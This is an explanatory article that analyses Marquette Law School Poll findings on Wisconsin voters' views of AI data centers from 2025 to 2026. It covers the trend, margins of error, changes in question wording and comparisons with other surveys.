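# Wisconsin opinion on AI data centers in the Marquette Law School Poll, 2025–2026

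## What the Marquette poll found about data centers

The Marquette Law School Poll is a recurring survey of Wisconsin voters that Marquette University's law school, in Milwaukee, has conducted since 2012. Since October 2025, the pollsters have asked whether the benefits of the large data centers planned for the state outweigh the costs, or the costs outweigh the benefits. The share of registered voters who said the costs outweigh the benefits rose from 55% in October 2025 to 70% in February 2026 and 78% in August, then fell to 74% in September.

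### Data centers in Wisconsin

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software. Banks, hospitals and websites have relied on them for decades, but few people outside the industry had opinions about them. AI has increased their scale because training and running a large model takes many thousands of specialized chips operating day and night. The biggest new sites use as much electricity as a city, and operators cool the chips with air, water or both.

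Developers look for large tracts of land near high-voltage power lines, with access to water and favorable tax rules. Wisconsin has the land, Lake Michigan, a cool climate and Chicago's network hub just over the border. Since 2023, the state has also exempted qualifying data centers from sales tax on their equipment. According to Martinez (2026), in *Wisconsin Voters Hate Data Centers, But May Not Affect Election*, President Trump's 2025 spending bill also gave tax breaks to companies building data centers.

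Data centers were a local issue for Wisconsin voters. Shortly before the first of these surveys, Microsoft gave up plans for one in the state after residents objected. Meta announced a site in Beaver Dam in November 2025, and Wisconsin Public Radio (2026) reported construction there the following April. When a proposal came before the Wisconsin Rapids planning commission in August 2026, Martinez saw many residents speak against it and nobody speak for it.

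### The poll and its standing

Political scientist Charles Franklin has directed the poll since it began. Marquette describes it as the most extensive statewide polling project in Wisconsin's history. Its main strength is that it has repeated questions over many years, so on some subjects Franklin can compare this year's answers with those from 2012 or 2013.

FiveThirtyEight, a website that graded pollsters until ABC News closed it in 2025, placed Marquette near the top of its 2024 list. In its one well-known miss, Marquette's last survey before the 2016 presidential election had Hillary Clinton six points ahead in Wisconsin, which Donald Trump won by less than one. Its final 2024 survey had Kamala Harris ahead by a point, and Trump won by about the same. That error of about two points is as small as can reasonably be expected from a poll of that size. This record concerns vote choice, which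 can be checked against election results. There is no comparable check on the share of voters who think data centers cost more than they bring in, so the poll's reputation is only indirect support for that finding.

For its August 2026 poll, Marquette drew 664 people from Wisconsin's list of registered voters and 227 from a panel that the survey firm SSRS recruits from postal addresses. Of these 891 people, 797 answered online and 94 spoke to an interviewer by telephone. Earlier polls in this period mixed the same two sources in similar proportions, with between 85% and 93% of respondents answering online.

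### The series

The trend comes mainly from the Marquette Law School Poll's August release, *Marquette Law Poll finds Crowley leading Tiffany among likely voters* (2026), which lists the first five readings together. The September row below comes from Martinez's article, which gives only the costs figure. All percentages are of registered voters.

| Wave | Interview dates | Voters in the wave | Voters who got this question | Costs outweigh benefits | Benefits outweigh costs |
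|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 15–22 | 846 | 423 | 55% | 44% |
| February 2026 | February 11–19 | 818 | 818 | 70% | 29% |
| March 2026 | March 11–18 | 850 | 850 | 69% | 30% |
| July 2026 | July 8–16 | 838 | 838 | 76% | 22% |
| August 2026 | August 12–20 | 891 | 445 or 446 | 78% | 21% |
| September 2026 | September 16–23 | – | – | 74% | – |

Most of the 23-point rise between October and August came in two steps. The first 15 points came by February, which the Marquette Law School Poll (2026) called a "substantial shift" in its release that month. A month later, the Marquette Law School Poll (2026) reported that opinion had "hardly changed". Another seven points came by July, and the poll described the August figure as having "inched up further".

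Each shift occurred between polls about four months apart, so the series can't show whether voters changed their minds in November or in late January, or whether they did so all at once. Marquette also surveyed Wisconsin in May 2026, about a failed bill on the state's budget surplus, but its data center trend has no entry for that month.

To fit more subjects into one survey, Marquette sometimes puts a question to a random half of the sample, as it did with data centers in October 2025 and August 2026 (see the fourth column). The two most quoted figures, 55% and 78%, therefore come from the fewest interviews and have the widest margins of error. The Washington Examiner's *Wisconsin voters believe data center costs not worth the benefit* (2025) gave the number of respondents as 846, which is the whole October sample, but the Marquette Law School Poll (2025) lists data centers among the items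 for half-samples of 423.

Two more waves followed before the election for governor on November 3, 2026. Marquette released the first on September 30, according to *Marquette poll* (Calvi, 2026), a story about the governor's race. Its data center figure reached the public in Martinez's article of October 20, which attributes 74% to "the most recent" Marquette poll, and the most recent Wisconsin wave on that date was September's. The fall from 78% to 74% is too small to tell apart from chance, given the half-sample in August, but the latest figure counts against the claim that opposition "has kept rising" since the summer.

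The last wave, with interviews on October 14–22, 2026, came out on October 28. The highlights in *Marquette Law School Poll finds Crowley at 51%, Tiffany 44%* (Conway, 2026) include the finding that voters saw David Crowley, the Democratic candidate for governor, as doing more on data centers than the Republican, Tom Tiffany. They don't include a figure on the costs and benefits of data centers. Any October figure would have to come from the wave's full results, and until those are checked, September's 74% is the latest figure to cite.

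### Not an even split

In October 2025, the Marquette Law School Poll found that 55% of Wisconsin voters thought the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits, while 44% thought the opposite. The poll's release described the 55% as "a majority of voters statewide". By February 2026, the split had widened to 70–29. The common summary that opinion went "from an even split to 70–30" rounds the February result fairly but is wrong about October, when the costs side led by 11 points.

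The mistake may have come from Franklin's comment at the time, in the Washington Examiner, that there was "no difference by party" in the answers. Republicans, independents and Democrats had answered nearly alike, which could have been misread as voters being evenly split. The error turns a 15-point rise into one of 20. It also wrongly implies that a neutral public turned hostile over one winter, when the public already leaned against data centers and then leaned much harder.

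In the Marquette Law School Poll, the share of Wisconsin registered voters who said the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits rose from 55% in October 2025 to 70% in February 2026. The October question, however, had a slightly different introduction, which mentioned Microsoft's withdrawn project.

### How unusual the change was

Franklin called the shift from October to February "one of the most sudden changes in public opinion" in the poll's 14 years. The remark appears in the summer 2026 issue of the law school's magazine, which contrasts the shift with the gradual change in opinion on school spending (Marquette Law School, 2026).

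Since 2013, Marquette has asked voters whether it is more important to reduce property taxes or to increase spending on public schools. The share who put property taxes first rose from 32% in August 2018 to 60% in February 2026, the highest figure in the 26 polls Marquette lists. That 28-point change is larger than the 23-point change on data centers, but it took seven and a half years. The largest change between consecutive readings was nine points, over almost two years.

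Opinion on school spending has changed slowly, but the poll has also recorded quick shifts. Approval of Governor Tony Evers rose 14 points in about five weeks, from 51% in late February 2020 to 65% in late March, as the first Covid shutdowns began. That was faster than any change in the data center series. In 2025 the share of voters inclined to reject a local referendum raising taxes for schools grew from 46% in June to 57% in October. The words "one of" in Franklin's remark therefore matter, and people who repeat it should keep them.

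The data center figure has not moved back toward its starting point, which is arguably more striking than how quickly it changed. It has been 69% or higher in every wave since February. Surges in approval during a crisis usually fade, and Evers's approval was back at 51% by early September 2020.

### Reading the tables and finding the documents

Marquette publishes results for two populations. Registered voters are people on the state's voter rolls. Likely voters, in Marquette's usage, are the registered voters who say they are certain to vote in the coming election, and in October 2026 the group also took in those who had already cast a ballot. The size of the group depends on the election: 597 of 850 respondents in March, ahead of a state Supreme Court race, and 738 of 891 in August, ahead of the vote for governor. The figures in the data center series all describe registered voters. They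 shouldn't appear in a sentence about "likely voters", or about "Wisconsinites" in general, since adults who have not registered are outside the sample. (Some of those adults may vote all the same, because Wisconsin allows registration on election day.)

In each results table, a line under the title gives the population, each row is a wave or a group of voters, each column is an answer, and the exact question appears at the bottom. The benefits column comes first in the statewide data center tables, so the first number for August, 21%, is the share who chose benefits. The two answers add up to 98% or 99% because of rounding and the few people who gave neither answer. In the tables by party, each percentage is a share of that party's voters, such as 64% of Republicans in August, so the figures for the three groups do not add up to a meaningful total. The July release of the Marquette Law School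 Poll puts the newest wave at the top of the statewide table but at the bottom of the party table right after it. In the March release, the table numbers in the captions do not match those in the text, so searching for "data centers" is quicker than looking for a table by number.

Changes in a percentage are in percentage points. A rise from 55% to 78% is 23 points, not 23%, since 78 is about 42% more than 55. Some writers prefer to report the lead of one answer over the other, which grew from 11 points to 57 over the same period. This is legitimate, but the lead grew by 46 points, twice as much for the same change in opinion, so readers need to know which measure the writer is using.

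For most purposes the press release is enough. It has the trend, the main breakdowns and Marquette's own description of the result, along with the dates, the sample size and the list of half-sample questions at the end. The website of the Marquette Law School Poll keeps these under "Poll Release". The rest is under "Results & Data", and each document there answers a different need:

- The questionnaire has the full wording and the order of the questions. It is the place to check what people had already heard about by the time they reached data centers.
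- The full results, which pollsters call toplines, give the statewide percentages for every question, including many that never make it into a release.
- The breakdowns, or crosstabs, give the same answers by party, age, region and other groups.
- The methodology statement explains how Marquette drew the sample and weighted it to match the state's voters, and it is the document to open before treating a difference between two waves as real.

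The site also has interactive versions of the toplines and crosstabs.

Marquette also runs national surveys, asks about data centers in them, and posts them on the same pages as its Wisconsin polls. Wisconsin Public Radio covered one from April 2026, a month with no Wisconsin wave. Another was conducted on September 2–9, two weeks before the Wisconsin interviews that produced the 74% figure. A citation to "Marquette poll, September 2026" could refer to either September poll, so the word "Wisconsin" and the interview dates belong in every reference to the Wisconsin series.

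## Whether the change is larger than sampling error

The 15-point rise between October 2025 and February 2026 is too large to be sampling error. The rise between March and July is probably real, but the changes from February to March and from July to August are small enough that sampling error would often produce them even if opinion hadn't changed.

### How Marquette chooses its respondents

Each wave of the Marquette Law School Poll includes fewer than 900 of Wisconsin's more than three million registered voters. The March 2026 wave included 850, 619 from the state's voter registration list and 231 from the SSRS Opinion Panel, a standing group of people who have agreed to take surveys. In all, 771 people answered online and 79 by telephone.

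According to Franklin (2025), in *Methodology*, SSRS gets the voter list from L2, a company that sells voter data, and uses the entries that include a telephone number or an email address. It sorts these voters into 120 groups by region, age, type of contact details and estimated support for Trump, then draws names at random within each group. SSRS contacts the selected voters by email, text message or up to two phone calls. The panel, which SSRS recruits mainly by postal address, can also reach voters whose contact details are missing from L2's file.

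In October, SSRS tried to reach 22,372 people from the voter list and interviewed 641 of them, a little under 3%. It also invited 355 panel members and interviewed 205. Most people SSRS approaches never join the panel, and counting them brings the panel's response rate down to about 3% as well.

Those who do answer are not a perfect miniature of the electorate. SSRS therefore gives each respondent a weight, a number that determines how much that person's answers count. It calculates the weights in three stages:

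1. The first stage corrects for unequal chances of selection. If SSRS invited one in 100 voters from one group and one in 200 from another, each respondent from the second group counts double.
2. The second corrects for unequal response. Respondents from groups that answered less often get larger weights.
3. The third adjusts the whole sample until it matches known or estimated figures for Wisconsin's registered voters. These cover age, education, sex and marital status, party, region, and whether and how people voted in 2024.

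SSRS then trims the largest weights so that no single interview has too much influence. It also produces a second set of weights that adjusts for how respondents say they voted for president in 2024. Using the second set makes almost no difference to the precision of the October poll.

### Whether the method changed

The method was nearly the same in February. *Methodology* (Franklin, 2026) describes the same firm, the same two sources and the same three stages of weighting. Both polls included 205 panel interviews. One regional category in the weighting changed slightly. The area around the city of Milwaukee was defined as its county in October and as its larger television market in February.

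The partisan makeup of the samples didn't change either. Both were 46% Republican, 42% Democratic and 13% independent, counting leaners (independents who say they are closer to one party) as partisans. So the shift can't be due to a larger share of Democrats in the February sample.

Telephone interviews fell from 123 to 81, or from about 15% of the sample to 10%. People sometimes answer differently when speaking to an interviewer, but this drop is too small to matter much. Even if every telephone respondent had chosen benefits and every online respondent had chosen costs, it would have raised the costs figure by only about five points, a third of the actual rise.

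Only half of the October sample got the question, which affects the margin of error. Marquette also removed the reference to Microsoft from the introduction, as BridgeTower Media (2026) pointed out when reporting the July result. The margin of error does not account for this change in wording.

(Readers who check the February statement will find the October interview dates repeated in its numbered list. They appear to be left over from the earlier document, since the survey description at the top gives February 11–19.)

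### The margin of error and the design effect

The margin of error for a percentage is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(D × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where *n* is the number of people who answered, *p* is the percentage written as a fraction, and *D* is the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance. Without the 1.96, the formula gives the standard error, which is the typical distance between a poll's figure and the true one when chance is the only source of error. Multiplying by 1.96 widens this into a range that should include the true figure in 95 polls out of 100. Pollsters publish the margin for a result of 50%, where it is largest.

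The published margin of error implies a design effect of 1.80. A simple random sample of 846 people, the October sample size, would have a margin of 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 846), or 3.4 points. Marquette published a margin of 4.5 points, which is 1.34 times as large, and the design effect is the square of that ratio.

SSRS's technical report, which Franklin attaches to the October statement, confirms the design effect of 1.80. Franklin's summary in the same document gives it as 1.34, which is the square root of 1.80. Marquette's margins are correct, but using 1.34 as *D* in the formula gives a margin of 3.9 points instead of 4.5. Franklin includes SSRS's figure of 1.57 for February, and the margin of 4.4 points published for March implies a design effect of about 1.7.

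Dividing a poll's number of interviews by its design effect gives the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise. For October's 846 interviews, that size is about 470. The poll asked only 423 of those people the data center question, so the 55% figure is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 235, with a margin of error of 6.4 points.

### Testing the rise from October to February

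The difference between two polls' results includes the sampling error of both. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. The standard error was 3.2 points in October, when the result was 55% among 423 people, and 2.0 points in February, when it was 70% among 818. The standard error of the difference is therefore 3.8 points.

The 95% range for the change is therefore 15 points plus or minus 7.5, or roughly 8 to 22. If opinion had stayed the same, fewer than one in 10,000 pairs of polls like these would differ by 15 points or more, so chance in the selection of respondents isn't a plausible explanation for the rise.

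A reader relying on the Washington Examiner's report would mistakenly use the whole October sample of 846 and get a standard error of about 3 points and a range of 9 to 21. That range is too narrow, but the conclusion is the same.

The calculation treats the two samples as independent, but some people may have answered in both waves, since SSRS invited about 350 members of the same panel each time. Such overlap would normally make the estimate of change slightly more precise, because a person's answers tend to be similar from one wave to the next.

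### The later changes

The table below applies the same test to the other waves. The design was the same in the summer. Rodbart and Gilden (2026) reported on the July fieldwork for SSRS in *MLSP 89 July Methodology*, and the Marquette Law School Poll's *MLSP 90 August Methodology* lists the same two sources. The calculations for July and August assume a design effect of 1.8, the highest of the three earlier values, and treat August as a half-sample.

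| Comparison | Change in costs share | Standard error | 95% range | Larger than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to February | +15 | 3.8 | +8 to +22 | Yes |
| February to March | −1 | 2.9 | −7 to +5 | No |
| March to July | +7 | 2.9 | +1 to +13 | Probably |
| July to August | +2 | 3.3 | −4 to +8 | No |
| February to August | +8 | 3.3 | +2 to +14 | Yes, narrowly |
| October to August | +23 | 4.2 | +15 to +31 | Yes |

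"No" in the last column means that the polls can't detect a change, but opinion may still have changed. Between February and March, for example, the costs share could have risen by as much as five points or fallen by as much as seven without the two polls detecting it.

The rise from March to July is the hardest to classify. Taken alone, it passes the usual test, since a seven-point gap would appear about once in 70 tries if opinion had not changed. But it is one of four changes between consecutive waves from October to August, and making more comparisons raises the odds that one will look large by luck. The chance that at least one of four would reach this level is roughly 6%, just above the conventional limit of 5%. The evidence is somewhat stronger in the other half of the question, where the share choosing benefits fell eight points, from 30% to 22%.

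Combining waves shows that opposition very likely rose a second time after the spring, by a smaller amount. February and March together contain 1,668 interviews on this question, and July and August contain about 1,284. The costs share averaged just over seven points higher in July and August, with a 95% range of about 3 to 11 points. Adding September's 74% lowers the difference to about six points, which is still larger than chance would explain if that wave was about the size of the others.

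September's figure is much less informative on its own. It was four points above February's, a gap too small for two separate polls of this size to establish a difference. It was 19 points above October's, far more than chance could produce.

In a poll of this size, a change from one month to the next would need to be about six or seven points before anyone could be reasonably confident that it was real. News reports tend to treat even smaller changes as trends. The Center Square, a news service, began its August story by saying that data centers "continue to become less popular in Wisconsin". They were less popular than in October 2025, but the two-point increase since July was not evidence of a further decline.

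### Whether October's 55% was a majority

In October, 55% of respondents said the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits, but it is less certain that a majority of the electorate agreed. With a margin of error of 6.4 points, the true share could have been from about 48% to 61%.

In the full results of the Marquette Law School Poll (2025), 230 respondents after weighting said the costs were greater, 184 said the benefits were greater, and 8 gave neither answer. If exactly half of Wisconsin's voters had thought the costs were greater, a poll of this design would still have shown 55% or more about one time in 13. A majority is therefore likely, but the evidence falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

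The 11-point lead of costs over benefits is also within the margin of error. A lead has a larger margin of error than either percentage because a person who switches from one answer to the other lowers one percentage and raises the other. Here the margin is almost 13 points, so the true result could have been anything from costs leading by 24 points to benefits leading by 2.

The poll found a majority, but the half-sample's margin of error is wide enough that voters overall could be evenly split. The full-sample margin of 4.5 points would give a range of 50.5% to 59.5%, which excludes an even split, so the choice of margin matters more here than it does for the change since October.

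February is much clearer. The margin around 70% is about four points, which puts the true share between 66% and 74%.

### What the margin of error leaves out

The margin of error accounts only for chance in who was selected. It would be the same if the poll systematically missed people who like data centers, or if every respondent misunderstood the question.

Nonresponse is the most obvious risk, since about 97% of the people SSRS tries to reach from the voter list don't complete an interview. Weighting corrects for this only if the people who respond resemble those who don't within each category. A 40-year-old Republican graduate who answers political surveys may follow local planning disputes more closely than one who doesn't answer them, and weighting by age, party or education wouldn't correct for that difference.

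Nonresponse bias matters less when measuring a change in opinion than when measuring its level. If the poll overstated opposition by five points in both October and February, the two errors would cancel and the 15-point rise would be accurate. Nonresponse could have produced the rise only if it changed between the two polls in a way that the weighting didn't correct.

As a check, the change can be compared with changes on other questions between October and February. The half of the October sample that was asked about data centers was also asked several questions about schools. In that group, 57% were inclined to reject a local school referendum, the same as in February. The share who put property taxes ahead of school spending rose from 56% to 60%. Among all respondents, approval of Trump fell from 46% to 44%, and the share who follow politics most of the time rose from 59% to 60%, according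 to the full results of the Marquette Law School Poll (2026).

Opinion on tariffs was less steady. The share who thought tariffs were hurting Wisconsin farmers fell from 62% to 55%, but the change on data centers was twice as large. If an unusual set of respondents had caused the change on data centers, their answers on some of these other subjects would probably have been unusual too.

Coverage is a separate problem that arises when some voters have no chance of being selected. The panel covers some voters whose contact details are missing, and the poll includes a few people who say they plan to register (22 in October), but Marquette interviews only in English. These limits changed little between waves, so they are unlikely to explain a sudden shift.

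Weighting also involves judgment, because pollsters have to decide what the electorate looks like. The data journalist G. Elliott Morris (2026) found that seniors made up 36% of the group State Navigate's July sample for Wisconsin's August 2026 Democratic primary, while two separate selections from L2's voter file put them at 52–53% of the primary electorate. An error of that kind can change which candidate leads in a poll of a close primary without changing the published margin of error.

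Marquette has an easier task in the data center series because registered voters are a better-defined group than future primary voters, but there is still some room for disagreement. Morris (2026), in *What percent of Wisconsin likely Democratic primary voters are ages 18-30?*, noted that voters under 30 made up 18% in Marquette's published tables, compared with 14% of 2024 general election voters in a census survey. Morris attributed the gap to Marquette weighting to all registered voters before selecting likely voters.

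The effect on the data center figures would be small. If voters under 30 differed from everyone else by 20 points on the question, reducing their share from 18% to 14% would change the statewide result by less than one point. Because Marquette used the same age categories in October and February, most of any error would cancel when the two polls are compared.

Wording is the only source of error that clearly changed between those waves. The calculations above show that the answers differed by more than chance, but they can't separate a change of opinion from the effect of removing the mention of Microsoft from the introduction.

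### The 2026 election as a test of the poll

The official vote count provides a direct check on an election poll. In Marquette's final survey before the election for governor, Crowley led Tiffany 51% to 44% among 668 likely voters, with 4% undecided, and 47% to 44% among all 818 registered voters. The likely-voter figures are the better comparison with the certified result because many of the other respondents probably did not vote.

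Comparing the poll's lead with the certified result is a fairly weak test of the poll. Conway gives a margin of error of 4.7 points for each candidate's percentage and notes that the margin for the lead is twice as large. Crowley's seven-point lead was therefore compatible with anything from a Tiffany win by about 2 points to a Crowley win by about 16. A certified margin close to seven points would be encouraging, but a moderately biased poll could also come that close by luck. A miss of four or five points would not show a flaw in the method.

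Even a very accurate forecast would be better evidence for Marquette's election polling than for its data center figures. Marquette includes party in its weights, and party nearly determines the vote for governor. Among likely voters, 92% of Republicans supported Tiffany and 98% of Democrats supported Crowley. A sample with the right balance of partisans will usually come close to the election result, even if its Republicans and Democrats are unusual in other ways.

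Correcting the party balance would have barely changed the data center result, because the costs share in October 2025 differed by only three points between Republicans and Democrats. If people who dislike large construction projects were more willing to take the survey, the poll could have been wrong about data centers even if it was right about the election.

The questions also differ. A poll question about Crowley and Tiffany offers nearly the same choice as the ballot, and most voters have decided by late October. Nobody in Wisconsin votes on whether the benefits of data centers outweigh the costs. Some respondents may never have considered the issue until Marquette asked, and their answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked.

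## What the question measures and how other polls ask it

The Marquette question measures whether voters think the benefits of Wisconsin's planned data centers outweigh the costs. It doesn't measure how strongly they feel or whether they would block a particular project. Pollsters who asked other questions in 2026 mostly found more people against data centers than for them, but the figures depend heavily on wording. When one survey described data centers in favorable terms, more voters supported than opposed having one in their community.

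### Two versions of the question

Since February 2026, the question has opened with the statement that there are "several large data centers being proposed or under construction in Wisconsin". Respondents are then asked "Which comes closer to your opinion, even if neither is exactly right" and choose between two answers: the benefits of the data centers outweigh the costs, or the costs outweigh the benefits.

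The first sentence of the October version also included the words "though Microsoft recently announced it would not build one after facing community opposition" after "Wisconsin". The Marquette Law School Poll printed both versions under its February results.

The extra clause could have raised the costs share. Respondents learned from it that people in one community had objected and that a very large company had then backed out, which may have suggested objections to those who had never thought about data centers. If it pushed people toward the costs answer, fewer than 55% would have chosen that answer under the later wording, and the true rise by February was more than 15 points.

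The clause could also have lowered the share who chose costs. The same news implies that residents can stop a project they don't want, which makes the remaining projects less threatening. Some people may even have seen it as a loss because a big investor was going elsewhere. If the clause did lower the share, more than 55% would have chosen costs under the later wording, and part of the 15-point rise is an artefact of dropping the clause.

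The first effect seems somewhat more likely, because the clause ends with "community opposition" and gives no reason to want a data center. But this is a guess about how people heard the sentence, and Marquette didn't run the experiment that would have tested it.

### What a split-sample test looks like

In a split-sample test, the pollster randomly divides one sample in half and gives each half a different version of a question. Because the split is random, the two halves' answers should differ only because of chance and the wording. If the gap is larger than chance would explain, the wording made a difference.

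In March 2026, shortly after the United States attacked Iran, Marquette tested whether naming President Trump in a question changed the answers. It asked half of its Wisconsin sample about "U.S. military attacks on Iran" and the other half about "President Trump ordering the U.S. military attacks on Iran". When the question left out Trump's name, 40% approved and 59% disapproved, compared with 37% and 62% when it included his name. Marquette judged the difference too small to be statistically significant and combined the two halves.

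The test could easily have missed a real effect of three or four points. With about 425 people in each half and a design effect of about 1.7 for that wave, the standard error of the gap between the halves is 4.4 points, so the gap would have had to be about nine points to be statistically significant.

A month later, Marquette tested its national data center question in the same way. Half the respondents read that "Tech companies like Google and Meta (Facebook)" were investing billions, and the other half read only that "companies" were. According to the Marquette Law School Poll (2026), 72% of the first group and 67% of the second said the costs outweigh the benefits. This gap was also not statistically significant, with a 95% range of about −1 to +11 points.

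This is the closest available evidence on the effect of the Microsoft clause, though not very close. It suggests that naming a big technology company slightly raises the share choosing costs, if it has any effect. If the clause had an effect of the same size in October, only about 50% would have chosen costs without it, and the rise to February was closer to 20 points than 15. However, the national question described Google and Meta as building data centers, while the Wisconsin question described Microsoft as having given up.

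Some changes in wording have much larger effects. In the same March survey, 57% of Wisconsin voters favored deporting immigrants who are in the country illegally. Only 39% did when the question added that the immigrants had lived in the country for years, had jobs and had no criminal record. But those words change the policy people are judging. The Microsoft clause added background without changing the two answer choices, so it is more like adding Trump's name to the Iran question.

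The clause about Microsoft may have had some effect, but it is unlikely to explain most of the shift. For chance to account for the rest of the rise to February, the clause would need to have lowered October's costs share by about eight points. It would also need to have affected almost only Democrats and independents, since the Republican figure barely moved between the two waves, and it's hard to see why it would.

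It has no bearing on the later rise, from 70% in February to 78% in August, because Marquette used the same wording throughout. A writer who wants to avoid the problem can cite those two figures, although the eight-point rise is only barely statistically significant.

Earlier questions in an interview can influence later answers, even when the wording stays the same. In February, Marquette also had respondents pick the most important benefits and costs of data centers from two lists. Reading the list of costs first could make respondents more likely to choose the costs answer. When comparing waves closely, it therefore helps to check the order of the questions as well as their wording.

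### Judging the costs, opposing a site and wanting a ban

Respondents who say the costs outweigh the benefits are giving an overall judgment of the data centers planned for Wisconsin. The question doesn't specify which costs count or who bears them, so one respondent may be thinking of electric bills and another of AI's effect on jobs.

Voters who think the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits can still disagree about policy. Some may want the state to negotiate better terms, while others may believe that landowners should be free to sell. In August, 78% said the costs were greater, while 67% favored banning construction for at least a year, according to WisBusiness' *Poll finds two-thirds of voters favor one-year ban on data center construction* (2026).

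Someone might think data centers are good for Wisconsin but oppose one near their home. Someone else might think they are bad for the state but support one in their own town, expecting it to bring in tax revenue while neighboring towns share the strain on the grid. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports on a national poll in which about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centers in the country, and even more opposed building them in their own communities.

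News reports often merge these positions. In October 2025, the Washington Examiner wrote that 53% of Republicans, 55% of independents and 56% of Democrats "opposed data centers", but those were the shares who thought the costs were greater. Marquette does something similar in its own summaries, and the highlights of its August release begin the item on data centers with "Opposition to data centers remains high". More accurately, 78% said the costs outweigh the benefits, though the shorthand is understandable.

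### What a forced choice does to weak opinions

Marquette's forced-choice question asks respondents to pick one of two positions, and nearly all do. It has no option for "about equal" or "don't know", and the phrase "even if neither is exactly right" encourages people with mixed feelings to pick a side.

Pollsters have good reason to leave out a middle answer. It attracts both people who are torn and people who would rather not think about the question, and it hides which way they lean. A forced choice shows which way people lean, but it counts a slight preference the same as a strong one.

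This affects how to read the change as well as the level. Suppose voters were placed on a scale from 0, for those who see only benefits, to 100, for those who see only costs. If 15% of voters stood at 48 in October and each moved four points toward costs, all of them would pass the middle. The costs share would rise by 15 percentage points, even though none of them had changed their mind very much.

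Something like this is plausible for October 2025. In the Washington Examiner at the time, Franklin treated data centers as a new issue that candidates had not yet campaigned on. Many respondents probably had only loosely held opinions, which change easily. Marquette's question can't show whether many of these people shifted slightly or fewer shifted a lot.

Surveys that offer a middle answer give some idea of how many people hold weak views. In September 2026, the UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) reported that 65% of its 1,000 respondents opposed an AI data center in their local community and 11% supported one, while about a quarter did neither. Nearly half of the sample was strongly opposed, and only 5% was strongly in favor. Even if everyone who did neither had sided with the supporters when made to choose, opponents would still have led by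 about 65 to 35.

A survey with a more attractive middle answer produced a very different picture. Morning Consult interviewed 2,202 registered voters on July 17–19, 2026, for ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), an advocacy group that favors AI regulation. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) gives these results:

- 42% said data centers provide benefits but should have to disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules that protect residents.
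- 29% said the costs outweigh the benefits and communities should limit construction.
- 14% said the benefits are important and communities should support construction.
- 15% were not sure.

Less than a week later, Marquette began a national survey in which 73% said the costs were greater. ARI's 29% is compatible with that result because people who chose its costs answer also had to support limiting construction, and those who saw benefits could choose a middle answer without saying that the benefits outweigh the costs. The two surveys would agree if about three-quarters of those who chose the middle answer or were unsure leaned toward costs when given only two options. That seems possible, and it would mean that many of Marquette's 73% would accept data centers under stricter rules.

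ARI adds its first two groups and reports that 71% want "stronger rules or limits on construction". The sum is correct, but it combines people who mainly want conditions with people who want less building, so it doesn't measure the same thing as Marquette's figures.

### Whether respondents know enough to judge

The Badger Institute, a free-market think tank in Wisconsin, argued in *Plethora of polls show ‘emotional response to arguments,’ says Port mayor* that most reports on the February result had overlooked "how little respondents actually knew about data centers". It noted that 84% of women and 75% of men had answered "a little" or "nothing at all". Ted Neitzke, the mayor of Port Washington, who had helped arrange a very large data center deal there, called the polls "an emotional response to arguments against data centers".

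Those percentages come from a question about how much people had read or heard about data centers, which isn't the same as how much they knew. An electrician may understand power demand without having followed the news, and a person who has heard a lot may have heard false claims. But the Badger Institute is right that few voters had paid close attention. Judging by its figures, about one in five had heard a lot, three in five a little and one in five nothing.

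If opposition came from a lack of information, it should be lower among people who had heard more. The February figures don't show that:

| How much respondents had read or heard | Said costs outweigh benefits |
|---|---|
| A lot | 74% |
| A little | 68% |
| Nothing at all | 73% |

The differences are within sampling error. The first and last groups each contain roughly 150 people, so their percentages have margins of error of eight or nine points. The Marquette Law School Poll concluded that how much people had heard "is not related" to whether they thought the costs outweighed the benefits. With groups this small, a modest relationship could exist in either direction, but nothing suggests that opposition disappears among people who follow the subject.

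Among people who had heard a lot about data centers, 42% saw no benefits at all from them, compared with 17% of everyone else. Coverage may have convinced people that the benefits aren't real. It's equally possible that people who already disliked data centers were more likely to follow news about them. A single survey isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

The 73% among people who had heard nothing supports part of the Badger Institute's case. These respondents can hardly have weighed the costs and benefits of particular projects, and were probably applying a general attitude, perhaps about AI, big companies, or large buildings on farmland. Their answers are real opinions in the sense that the same attitudes could shape how they vote, but new information might change the answers more easily.

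Neitzke's argument that the problem is misleading claims is harder to test. People who have heard a lot would have heard more of those claims, which would be consistent with their 74%. The figures therefore count against the idea that people object because they haven't heard enough, but not against Neitzke's argument. To test it, a pollster would have to ask factual questions, such as how much water a planned site would use, and compare the opinions of people who answered correctly with those of people who didn't.

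The Badger Institute also cited a Pennsylvania survey in which about 32% of people who had seen *The Terminator* considered AI a significant threat, compared with 24% of those who hadn't. This is weak evidence that people aren't thinking carefully, because people who have seen a 1984 action film differ from those who haven't in age, sex and other ways. Either age or sex could explain the eight-point gap.

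Limited attention to data centers extends beyond Wisconsin. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (June 2026) found that few Americans said they knew a lot about data centers, although most expected them to harm the environment and local resources.

### Marquette's national surveys

Marquette's national surveys come closest to repeating the Wisconsin question. They use the same forced choice, but their introduction says that companies are "investing billions of dollars around the country" in data centers "to run artificial intelligence and other applications". They also sample adults whether or not they are registered to vote, and draw all respondents from the SSRS panel.

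The trend table in the July release of the Marquette Law School Poll (2026) covers four national waves. The table below sets them beside the nearest Wisconsin wave.

| National wave | Costs outweigh benefits, U.S. adults | Nearest Wisconsin wave | Costs outweigh benefits, Wisconsin registered voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 21–28, 2026 | 62% | February 11–19 | 70% |
| April 8–16 | 69% | March 11–18 | 69% |
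| May 20–26 | 71% | – | – |
| July 22–29 | 73% | July 8–16 | 76% |

In Wisconsin Public Radio's *Latest Marquette Poll Finds Deep Skepticism of Data Centers and AI* (2026), Franklin said the April national result almost exactly matched Wisconsin's in March. The comparison is fair but rough. The national question mentions AI and Wisconsin's doesn't, so a gap of a few points between the two series could come from the wording. In April, 83% of adults who thought AI was bad for society said the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits, while 62% of those who thought it was good said the benefits outweighed the costs. Mentioning AI in the question could therefore affect people's answers.

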